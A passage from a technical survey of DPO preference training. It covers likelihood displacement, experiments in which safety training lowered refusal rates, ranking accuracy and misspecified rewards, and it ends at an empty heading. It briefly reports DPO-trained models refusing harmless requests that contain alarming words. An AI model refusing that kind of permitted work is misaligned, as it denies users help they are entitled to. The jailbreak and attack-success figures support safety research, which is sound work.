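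These gains are weaker evidence about squeezing than the probability curves, because SAM often helps in ordinary supervised learning, where no response is pushed down. Luo and colleagues also found that the trained Mistral model had a flatter loss and did better on held-out pairs. Their theory has the same limitation as the original argument, since it treats each push separately, with a fixed hidden embedding, and so leaves out the cancellation between paired pushes.

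## Safety training that made models refuse less

Most answers to an unsafe request either refuse it or help with it, which makes it easier to see where displaced probability goes. Razin and colleagues therefore used refusals to look for harmful displacement in full-length responses, where their theory could not predict which answers would become more likely. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and both ended up refusing far fewer of them.

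### The refusal experiment

The two models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues removed 15 that lacked a human-labelled refusal or non-refusal. They trained on 85% of the rest (about 370 prompts) and tested on the other 15% (about 65).

Each model generated its own training data by writing two responses to every prompt. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both responses were of the same kind, a general reward model called PairRM chose between them. Each model then trained for one pass of DPO, about twelve steps, with β = 0.1.

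Safety training often has to balance refusals against helpfulness, but this training aimed only to make the models refuse. Even so, on the 370 training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts, and training with IPO also made the models refuse less.

The models refused less because of how the preference pairs were generated. They already refused most of the prompts, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals. Training on such a pair resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", and some of the probability that the refusals lost went to answers that helped with the request.

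Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties between two refusals at random instead of using PairRM, so PairRM's preferences cannot account for the fall in refusals.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs in which both responses were refusals, and separately only on pairs in which neither was. In both cases, the preferred responses became less likely and the models refused less often, as they had after training on the full data. The second case fits the comparison with No and Never less well. If training on two similar responses moves probability to the opposite kind of answer, training on non-refusals should have made the models refuse more.

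One possible explanation is that a large update can weaken refusal whenever the data do not clearly reinforce it. Razin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which SFT on apparently harmless examples also made models refuse less. Their own updates were large because they chose, for each model, the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value. This was fifty times the rate in their tests of the CHES score on UltraFeedback. The experiment shows that training on similar pairs can undo safety training, but smaller updates might do less damage.

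### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three changes on the same task:

- They added an SFT term for the preferred response to the loss.
- They replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench. Each gold pair sets a refusal against a non-refusal, with responses from a range of models and labels from people.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, meaning those whose two responses looked least alike to the model.

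All three prevented the fall in refusals, but they had very different effects on the preferred responses. The table gives the average change in those responses' log probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
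| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

After training on the filtered data, the preferred responses still became much less likely, but the models refused more often. Much of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals, so this displacement was benign. The filter only partly reduced the displacement, so it seems to have worked mainly by changing where the probability went. A developer who tracked only the log probability of the preferred responses would have ranked this remedy last.

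By contrast, the SFT term reversed the displacement but improved refusals less, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned its weight to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. This is probably because the term trains the model to imitate whichever response is preferred. When neither response is a refusal, it trains the model to help with an unsafe request.

The filter removed pairs with high CHES scores. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so filtering favoured pairs in which the label marked a real difference in safety. A developer who already has a judge's labels could get a similar effect by discarding every pair in which both responses are of the same kind, so the score would be more useful where no such labels exist.

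The comparisons are not exact, because training on the gold pairs used a learning rate five times lower than the other runs, and the filtered set contained only about 18 pairs. One pass over that set at the stated batch size of 32 is a single step, and less training could also mean a smaller drop in refusals. Shorter training can't be the whole explanation, because refusals rose instead of staying the same. Pairs of two non-refusals were also enough to reduce refusals, although they made up less than 30% of the data and provided at most four steps. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of the score from that of shorter training.

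Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. With more than that, refusal rates fell again.

### Safety training with other results

Razin and colleagues tested two fairly small models on one benchmark, with a few hundred prompts and no other training data, and they do not claim that DPO generally makes models less safe. Their starting point is realistic, though, because developers often train a model in several rounds on its own responses. After the first round, a model that has learned to refuse will produce many pairs of refusals.

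Elsewhere, DPO has made models much safer even as preferred responses lost probability. *Suan* tested it on eight model families, mostly using models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Pretrained models without chat training went through SFT on general instructions and then DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference data set. Across four collections of harmful requests, including SORRY-Bench, DPO was among the best methods at preventing unsafe answers. The paper plots the probabilities only for Gemma 2, where the preferred responses became markedly less likely during DPO.

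But the DPO models also rejected more harmless requests that merely contained alarming words, and their ordinary answers got worse. So the training shifted the models too far towards refusal. These models had no earlier safety training, and their preference pairs came from an existing data set, so their training data probably contained fewer pairs of nearly identical refusals than the data Razin and colleagues used.

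The paper also found that the quality of Llama 3.1's text collapsed under DPO when β was 0.01. Its rate of unsafe answers then no longer measured whether it would refuse, because a model that writes nonsense gives no useful help with a harmful request even if it doesn't refuse.

*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) reports a larger improvement in a narrower field. Using DPO to train a model to prefer refusals and safe answers cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 59.7% to 3.0%. On a separate set of 60 prompts, the rate fell from 30% to 10%.

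Safety training with DPO sometimes changes almost nothing. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to stop a Portuguese-language model with one billion parameters from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, which used the model's own responses, the margin reached 1.0 and reward accuracy was close to 100%, but the model's generated answers did not change, even on the training prompts. The paper attributes this to the small data set and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. The margin can reach 1.0 while compliance remains by far the most likely answer.

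### Preferred responses from a stronger model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that taking the preferred responses from a better model can produce much less safe models than training on a model's own responses. Using a better model might otherwise be a natural way to avoid pairs of similar refusals, because the two responses would differ clearly.

The experiment used six pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first received supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then direct preference optimization (DPO) for three passes through pairs built from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Every version of the experiment used the same prompts and differed only in the source of the responses.

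To measure safety, Wang and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rates for five of the data sources, and lower is better. For the first two sources, the dispreferred response came from the model in training. For the pool of 11 models and the source in the last column, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses.

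| Model | GPT-4o over own | Larger model over own | Pool of 11 models | Human-labelled pairs | Own responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 47% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 50% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 33% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 62% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 69% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 68% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

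Training on the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. Pairing human-chosen responses from the data set with the model's own was about as bad as using GPT-4o, with rates from 31% to 69%. When Wang and colleagues built the pairs from ordinary prompts instead, the source of the responses made little difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Repeating the safety experiment with prompts from Anthropic's HH data gave the same overall pattern.

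The size of the advantage depends on how attack success is measured. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked certain stock refusal phrases. By that count, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 66% of the time after training on its own responses and 64% after training on GPT-4o's, so the advantage disappears. The choice of measure also made a large difference for Mistral 7B v0.1 trained on human-labelled pairs, which scored 90% on the keyword count and 4% on the other measure. The keyword count probably overstates the danger, because an answer can avoid serious harm without using a standard refusal.

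Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a misleading difference in style. When every preferred response comes from GPT-4o and every dispreferred one from the model itself, the model can reduce the loss by moving away from its own style, regardless of whether the responses are safe. Two observations support this explanation. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps with the GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly with the model's own responses. A simple linear classifier could also distinguish the preferred GPT-4o responses from the dispreferred ones almost perfectly.

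However, they could not identify the cue. The attack success rate was 51% with pairs that set human-chosen responses against the model's own, and they tried three separate changes to those pairs. Matching the average lengths of the two kinds of response lowered the rate to 49%, removing odd formatting raised it to 60%, and choosing pairs with equal relevance to the prompt raised it to 53%. Across the models and data sources, the safest results came from pairs that were moderately difficult to classify, not from the hardest ones.

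This mechanism differs from likelihood displacement because a model that learns to imitate GPT-4o's style can make the preferred responses more likely and still fail to learn when to refuse. Wang and colleagues report no log probabilities for the preferred responses, so displacement may also have contributed. For instance, if GPT-4o and the model both refused a request, DPO would have lowered the probability of the model's own refusal. They also report no safety scores from before DPO, so their results show that some preference data produce less safe models than others, but not that DPO made any of these models less safe.

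The results seem to contradict those of Razin and colleagues, whose models became less safe when trained on their own responses but stayed safe when trained on responses from a mixture of other models. The explanation may be what distinguishes the two responses in each pair. The gold refusals and non-refusals both came from a range of models, so authorship predicted the label poorly, whereas in the pairs with GPT-4o it predicted the label perfectly. Wang and colleagues also chose the best and worst of several samples, which probably gave them more pairs with a real difference in safety, and their learning rate was a tenth of that in the refusal experiment.

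### Refusals lost during general preference training

Developers also run DPO on broad data sets meant to improve ordinary answers, and this can weaken refusals that a model learned during SFT. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from successive stages of training. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts, and SFT reduced this to 3.0% in the Instruct version. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% at the end of training.

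DPO also raised the unsafe rate in the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. These increases were small compared with the reduction from SFT, and the final models were still far safer than the pretrained one. The comparison tracks real models through training, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss function from that of the data.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives a more detailed breakdown for Tülu 3 8B, comparing the model after SFT with versions also trained with DPO on different preference data. It used three tests of whether a model refuses plainly unsafe requests and three of whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Higher scores mean safer behavior.

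| Training | Plain unsafe requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| DPO on Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| DPO on Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| DPO on Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Almost all the damage was to jailbreak resistance, which a test with direct requests would have missed. All four preference data sets drew on the Tülu 3 prompts, which probably rarely bring out useful differences in safety, according to the paper. But the choice of responses mattered too, since the jailbreak score fell by 0.9 points with one set and 15.4 with another.

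The paper attributes the worst result to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model being easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. It scored 57.6, against 71.1 for the smaller model, so the pairs may have rewarded less safe responses. That would be a fault in the labels, not displacement. It doesn't explain why the score also fell by 8.1 points with the Llama pairs, where the preferred responses came from the more resistant model.

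Refusal rates can fall much further in a smaller model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained versions of OLMo 2 1B that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. They then trained every version to refuse using the same SFT data, and ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After DPO, a version whose last pretraining text came from the web refused 32.2 percentage points less often, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The drop was 24.0 points for a version whose last pretraining text was about safety, although it had refused no more often than the web version before DPO.

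Because the preference data were identical, the difference between these two versions must come from the models' earlier training. Lu and colleagues then replaced DPO with GRPO and trained both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both learned it equally well, and both refused less often afterward, though the drop was again smaller in the version whose earlier training had ended with text about safety. The GRPO training used no preference pairs, so a drop in refusals after DPO is not enough to show that likelihood displacement caused it.

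## Why the trained model often still ranks the pair wrongly

Training can also fail on a preference pair without likelihood displacement, since the preferred response may gain probability and still be less likely than the dispreferred one. The DPO loss depends only on changes from the reference model, so a model can have a reward accuracy near 100% and still rank most pairs wrongly.

### Ranking accuracy in the models of 2024

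In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported ranking accuracies below 60% for four preference-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, some trained with DPO and some with RLHF. They tested each model on samples of 1,000 pairs from public data sets, where guessing would usually give 50%.

The most informative results come from AlpacaFarm, where several people judged each pair. The table shows accuracy for whole responses and per token. The per-token version averages log probability over the tokens, so a response doesn't lose just because it is longer. The "ideal" columns show what perfect training would achieve.

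| Model | Whole response | Ideal | Per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

All four models did worse than chance when ranked by the probability of the whole response. Length explains much of this, because people usually prefer the longer response and extra tokens lower its probability. But even when probability is measured per token, accuracy is only three or four points above chance.

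Preference training made little difference to ranking accuracy. Tülu 2 ranked 41.9% of the pairs correctly before DPO and 42.1% after, and Zephyr went from 41.5% to 42.1%. On one synthetic data set, Zephyr ranked 95% of pairs correctly when responses were scored per token, but the figure was already 94% before DPO.

### The best ranking that training could reach

Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order, because the objective also keeps the model close to the reference. Let c measure how strongly the reference model favours the dispreferred response:

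c = log [p_ref(y− | x) / p_ref(y+ | x)]

Under the earlier formula for perfect training, the logarithm of p(y+) / p(y−) rises from −c by (1/β) log(α / (1 − α)), where α is the share of raters who prefer y+. The preferred response therefore comes out ahead when

log(α / (1 − α)) > βc

When three in four raters prefer y+, the left side is 1.10, so perfect training corrects the ranking for any c below 11 at β = 0.1, but only for c below 0.11 at β = 10. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that satisfy the inequality.

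Chen and colleagues did not know the β used to train every model, so they calculated the ideal accuracy for five values between 0.01 and 10. The table shows the median, which is the result for the middle value, β = 1, because raising β can only lower the ideal accuracy. The difference between measured and ideal accuracy, which they call the alignment gap, ranges from 19 points for Gemma per token to 59 points for Llama 2 with whole responses. The pull towards the reference model therefore explains only a small part of the poor rankings, except perhaps for Gemma.

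The gap probably overstates the failure, though. When all four raters agreed, the calculation set the odds in favor of their choice at about 999 to 1, but four raters often agree even when wider opinion is divided. The ideal also assumes perfect training on these particular pairs. The developers of many of the models did not document their training data, so some of the gap may come from pairs the models weren't trained on.

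### How far the loss must fall

For a single pair, Chen and colleagues proved exactly how low the DPO loss must go before the ranking is right. The proof separates the trained model's part of the margin from the reference model's part:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(y+ | x) / p(y− | x)] + βc )

The ranking is right when the first term inside the brackets is zero or more, which means that the whole sum is at least βc. Since −log σ falls as the sum grows, this is the same as

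loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The table gives this threshold for β = 0.1. The last column shows how much of a pair's initial weight in the gradient remains when the pair reaches the threshold.

| c | How many times likelier y− is in the reference | Loss needed | Weight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.598 | 90% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.007 | 1.3% |

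Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If c is 50, the loss can fall to 0.01 while the model is still about 50 times as likely to write the dispreferred response as the preferred one. A value of 50 is not unusual for long texts, since it only takes a preferred response with fifty more tokens than the other, at a typical probability of 0.37 each.

The weight DPO gives a pair depends on the margin, not on the ranking, so its updates on a badly ranked pair weaken while the dispreferred response is still more likely under the model.

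Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, describe this as a badly placed target. In their formula, the reference model's log ratio sets how far ahead the preferred response must be before the push drops below its initial strength. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, this target is above zero, and DPO keeps pushing on a pair that doesn't need it, which they call overfitting. If the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, the target is below zero, and the push weakens too early, which they call underfitting.

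IPO has a stricter limit because its loss is zero when training has raised the log ratio by exactly 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. A pair with c = 10 therefore ends up in the wrong order if IPO fits it perfectly.

### Pairs that DPO rarely corrects

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic's HH data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs to see what happens on pairs a model has certainly trained on. They did three runs each with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B.

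In the Pythia run described in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched to the right one by the time the validation loss was lowest. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The other models behaved similarly, so poor generalisation cannot be the main reason for the low ranking accuracy.

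The hardest pairs tended to have long preferred responses. In one, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice, and the dispreferred reply is "You're welcome." For this pair c was 457.6, so at β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the model to rank the pair correctly.

The loss rose to 3.05 on this pair, and to 2.2 and 0.95 on two other very hard pairs. A loss above 0.693 means that the dispreferred response has become more likely relative to the preferred one since the start of training. The threshold doesn't explain this, because a small DPO step on a pair always increases that pair's own margin. Updates from other pairs probably outweighed that increase.

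The evidence is mixed on whether giving the wrongly ranked pairs more weight helps. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the weight of pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct was 54.7% with this loss and 48.2% with DPO. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 22.5% and 20.6%. Increasing the weight of wrongly ranked pairs instead gave worse results than DPO. However, the two changes were not equally strong, as the exponent that controls the reweighting was 0.05 for the reduction and 1 for the increase.

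Deng and colleagues had some success giving more weight to the harder pairs. Their method, AMaPO, starts from SimPO, which compares log probabilities per token, and sets a higher target for pairs whose score is below the batch average. On the same benchmark, it raised the win rate of a Llama 3 8B base model from 22.0% with SimPO to 26.4%. The gain for the Instruct model was smaller, from 44.7% to 46.1%, and a version without the adaptive scaling did better, at 47.2%.

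FocalPO and AMaPO define a wrong ranking differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. FocalPO compares how much each response's probability has changed from the reference model, while AMaPO compares the responses' current per-token probabilities. Neither result shows that correcting more raw rankings produces better text.

### Ranking accuracy in 2025

Deng and colleagues also measured how newer models rank responses after DPO. They used RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell a better response from a worse one regardless of style. The preferred response has the better style in easy pairs, the same style as the other response in normal pairs, and the worse style in hard pairs.

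| Model after DPO | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 89.8% | 58.7% | 18.7% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% | 54.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.3% | 55.5% | 12.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 89.6% | 55.4% | 15.1% | 53.4% |

The averages are close to the per-token results from 2024, but they hide that the models mostly favoured the response with the better style, regardless of which response was correct. The models may have had this preference before DPO, so the figures show only that DPO failed to remove it, not that DPO caused it.

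Rankings were better on UltraFeedback, the data set that supplied the training prompts. The four DPO models ranked 64.7% to 82.2% of pairs correctly when the prompts and response sources were familiar, and 60.3% to 72.9% when the prompts were new and the responses came from other models. The two Instruct models did best in the familiar setting. They had trained on the best and worst of five of their own responses, and those two probably differ more clearly in quality than the responses in an average pair.

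SimPO scored higher than DPO in most of these tests, but the comparison may not be fair. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by raw probabilities, then treat ranking by the score inside each loss as equivalent for nearly all methods. It isn't equivalent for SimPO, whose score averages the log probability over the tokens in a response. If the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log probability of −0.5, and the dispreferred one has 50 tokens with an average of −1, SimPO's score is higher for the preferred response. But the raw log probabilities are −100 and −50, so the dispreferred response is far more likely.

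### Whether a wrong ranking is a failure

The raw ranking can be wrong even when the model is the best one under the developer's RLHF objective. If three in four raters prefer y+, β is 0.1 and c is 50, the best model raises the log ratio by 11. The dispreferred response is still ahead by 39, and a model that reversed the order would have changed the log ratio by more than is optimal.

Length makes raw rankings even harder to interpret. A model might answer the VPN user with "You're welcome." once in a thousand conversations and give good advice in the rest, using a trillion equally likely wordings. Each wording would have a probability of about one in a trillion, so the stock phrase would be a billion times as likely as any of them. Every pair that compares one of these wordings with the stock phrase would count as a wrong ranking, even though 99.9% of the model's answers would be of the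 preferred kind.

If raw order is the wrong standard, the natural alternative is to measure the change relative to the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) call this contextual preference accuracy in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. A model is right about a pair when training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to that of the other response. Unlike ordinary reward accuracy with a single label per pair, this measure allows for disagreement among raters, so if 75% of raters prefer one response in every pair, the highest possible accuracy is 75%.

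A low DPO loss does guarantee something about this measure. Let P be a model's contextual preference accuracy and P* the highest possible value. Let L be its average loss on comparisons from the same source as the training data, and L* the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach. Then

P* − P ≤ √2 · √(L − L*)

As the loss approaches its minimum, the accuracy must approach its maximum. Wills and colleagues took this bound from standard classification theory, which applies because DPO amounts to predicting which of two responses a rater will choose.

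The bound is loose. If the loss is 0.01 above its minimum, accuracy can still be 14 points below the maximum, and guaranteeing accuracy within one point of the maximum requires a loss within 0.00005 of its minimum. When all raters agree, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Every pair that has moved in the wrong direction has a loss of at least 0.693, so if the average loss is 0.1, at most 14% of pairs have moved in the wrong direction.

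DPO may also be unable to reach L*, either because the network is too limited or because no set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences, a mismatch the paper measures with a quantity called triangle-curl. Even perfect contextual preference accuracy does not establish the raw order of the two responses. Wills and colleagues point out that, even then, both responses may have lost probability and the model's answers may not have improved.

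The argument for ranking responses by raw probability is that users receive text sampled from the raw probabilities. Chen and colleagues similarly object to the per-token version because nobody knows how to sample from length-adjusted probabilities.

This argument is strongest for short answers. If "Yes" is preferred to "No" but the model gives "No" more probability, users will see the wrong answer more often than the right one. The argument is much weaker for the VPN pair, where the probability of one paragraph is weak evidence of how often the model gives advice. Raw rankings are therefore most useful when the two responses have similar lengths and each has few alternative wordings.

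### How well the implicit reward generalises

The guarantee for contextual preference accuracy requires a low loss on new comparisons, which a low training loss does not ensure. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) by comparing DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model, which computes its score from the hidden embedding of the whole response. They trained both from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same pairs and loss.

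The table shows how often each gave the preferred response the higher reward.

| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit reward | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same source | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, reworded or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same source | 97.2% | 97.1% |
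| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward misranked more than a third of new pairs from the same source. So DPO can do poorly even when judged by the change relative to the reference model, the measure that suits it best. However, the implicit reward did better than the ordinary reward model on mathematics and code, which the paper does not explain.

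The weakness comes from how the implicit reward depends on individual tokens. In the simple case where responses are one token long and the hidden embeddings stay fixed, a DPO step changes only the table rows of the two tokens in the pair. If two other tokens never appear in the training data, their rows stay the same, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The implicit reward is therefore no help in distinguishing them, however long training lasts, and its accuracy on such tokens stays at 50%. An ordinary reward model instead learns a direction in embedding space, so it can score an unfamiliar token correctly if the token's embedding resembles those of familiar good answers.

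With longer responses, accuracy can fall far below 50%. Razin, Lin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained small models to prefer agreement. The ordinary reward model and the implicit reward both ranked all of the original responses correctly. On paraphrases with different words, the reward model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Training had therefore moved nearly all the paraphrased pairs in the wrong direction.

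Their formula for the change suggests why. When DPO makes one word more likely in some context, it takes probability from other words that fit the same context, often including the words of a paraphrase. However, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found that responses similar in meaning to the preferred one gained probability after a single step.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) supports the idea that scoring through token probabilities is the problem. It compared an ordinary reward model, one that sums token log probabilities, and the full DPO reward, which also includes the reference model. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source fell from each to the next. Razin, Lin and colleagues also tried removing the reference model and found that it did not explain the gap.

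Another possible explanation is that DPO is harder because the same model must learn both to judge responses and to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which judging an answer is much easier than writing one. The prompt describes a network of points, and a correct answer is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. The DPO model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model. Yet the DPO model produced no correct routes, even for networks in the training data.

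They also proved that, in general, the implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could then rank every such pair correctly by implicit reward and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer.

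### When rankings improve and answers get worse

A model can even write worse responses as it gets better at ranking fixed ones. Chen and colleagues saw ranking accuracy and win rate diverge while training a Pythia 2.8B model with DPO. They measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's answers. The loss on test data was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline.

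A second experiment multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A smaller factor makes wrong rankings easier to correct because it shrinks c in the threshold formula. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when the factor was 1.25 or more, but this relationship did not hold for smaller factors.

Chen and colleagues suspect that emphasizing the margin too much damages writing abilities the model acquired in pretraining. This would be consistent with the model shifting probability to poor responses outside the pairs, but they did not measure where the probability went.

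Zhang and Ranganath (2025), who both also worked on the 2024 ranking study, argue in *Preference learning made easy* that the win rate is the only measure of success that can be based on preference data alone. Their proof starts from two requirements. First, if a model and its opponent each give one fixed answer, the model's score must rise with the share of raters who prefer its answer. Second, if a model behaves like one system 30% of the time and another 70%, its score must be the average of their scores, weighted the same way. Only the win rate, or a version that rescales the raters' preferences without changing their order, meets both requirements.

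Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy fail the second requirement because they give each pair in the data the same weight, even if the model would almost never write either response. Zhang and Ranganath also show that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. They recommend that DPO users measure the win rate at several points during training and keep the version that scores best. Each measurement requires new responses and a judge, and both human and machine judges have biases.

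## How the best possible fit can reverse the preferred order

DPO can reverse a preference even when it has unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons and training finds the lowest possible loss. This can happen because the model is unable to produce probabilities that match the raters' rewards, or because the raters' preferences don't fit any set of rewards. In either case, the lowest loss is a compromise between comparisons, which can make the best response the least likely one.

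### Rewards that the model cannot express

DPO's derivation relies on the exact solution of the RLHF objective. A model can match this solution for every reward only if it can set the probability of each response independently. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes such independence and notes that even the derivation of the DPO loss needs it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under certain conditions.

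*Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) explains that real models don't meet this assumption. A reward function gives a score to every possible response to every possible prompt, while a typical open model has perhaps 7 or 13 billion adjustable numbers. The model can therefore express only a small part of all possible reward functions.

Gopalan and colleagues proved what DPO does when the true rewards lie outside that part. With unlimited data, it finds the implicit rewards that minimise

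sum over pairs of n · KL(P_true ‖ P_model)

Here n is the number of times raters compared the pair. P_true is the share of raters who prefer the first response, and P_model is the share that the implicit reward predicts.

If the model can express the true rewards, every term can be zero at once, so the counts make no difference. If it can't, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the pairs with the highest counts have the most influence. The result then depends on both what raters prefer and which responses the developers chose to compare.

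### An example with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues constructed a case with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The second response is the best. The model has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of the three responses are proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ), 1

The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Raising θ favours the first response, and lowering it favours the second. The third response's probability always stays between the other two, so no value of θ gives the correct order of second, first, third.

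Apart from a constant that cancels, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. A different value of βθ fits each pair:

| Pair | True difference in reward | Model's difference | Value of βθ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minus third | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| First minus second | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| Second minus third | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

Two of the three pairs fit best when θ is negative, which makes the best response more likely. But if most comparisons are between the first and third responses, that pair dominates the sum and θ becomes positive. At θ = 0.5, the probabilities of the three responses are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The second response, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.88.

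In a simulation, Gopalan and colleagues used 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of every other pair. They then repeated the simulation with ten comparisons of every pair. The results match the exact minimum of the loss at β = 1.

| Model | θ | First | Second (best) | Third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
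| DPO, counts 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

With the unbalanced counts, the trained model's implicit reward predicts that 69% of raters prefer the first response to the second, when the true share is 27%. It also predicts that 40% prefer the second to the third, when the true share is 88%. No other value of θ gives a lower loss on these data.

A moderate imbalance is enough. If raters compare the other two pairs equally often, θ becomes positive when the number of comparisons between the first and third responses exceeds about 3.6 times the number for each of the other pairs. At exactly that ratio, DPO leaves the model unchanged.

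IPO and DPO-Positive also moved in the wrong direction with the unbalanced counts. They did less damage mainly because they moved less, stopping at θ = 0.10, where the average reward is 0.97.

This failure goes further than likelihood displacement, because the best response becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely. The result holds at the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data on all three responses, so sparse data, poor coverage or the path of gradient descent cannot explain it.

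### Why RLHF would not lose reward here

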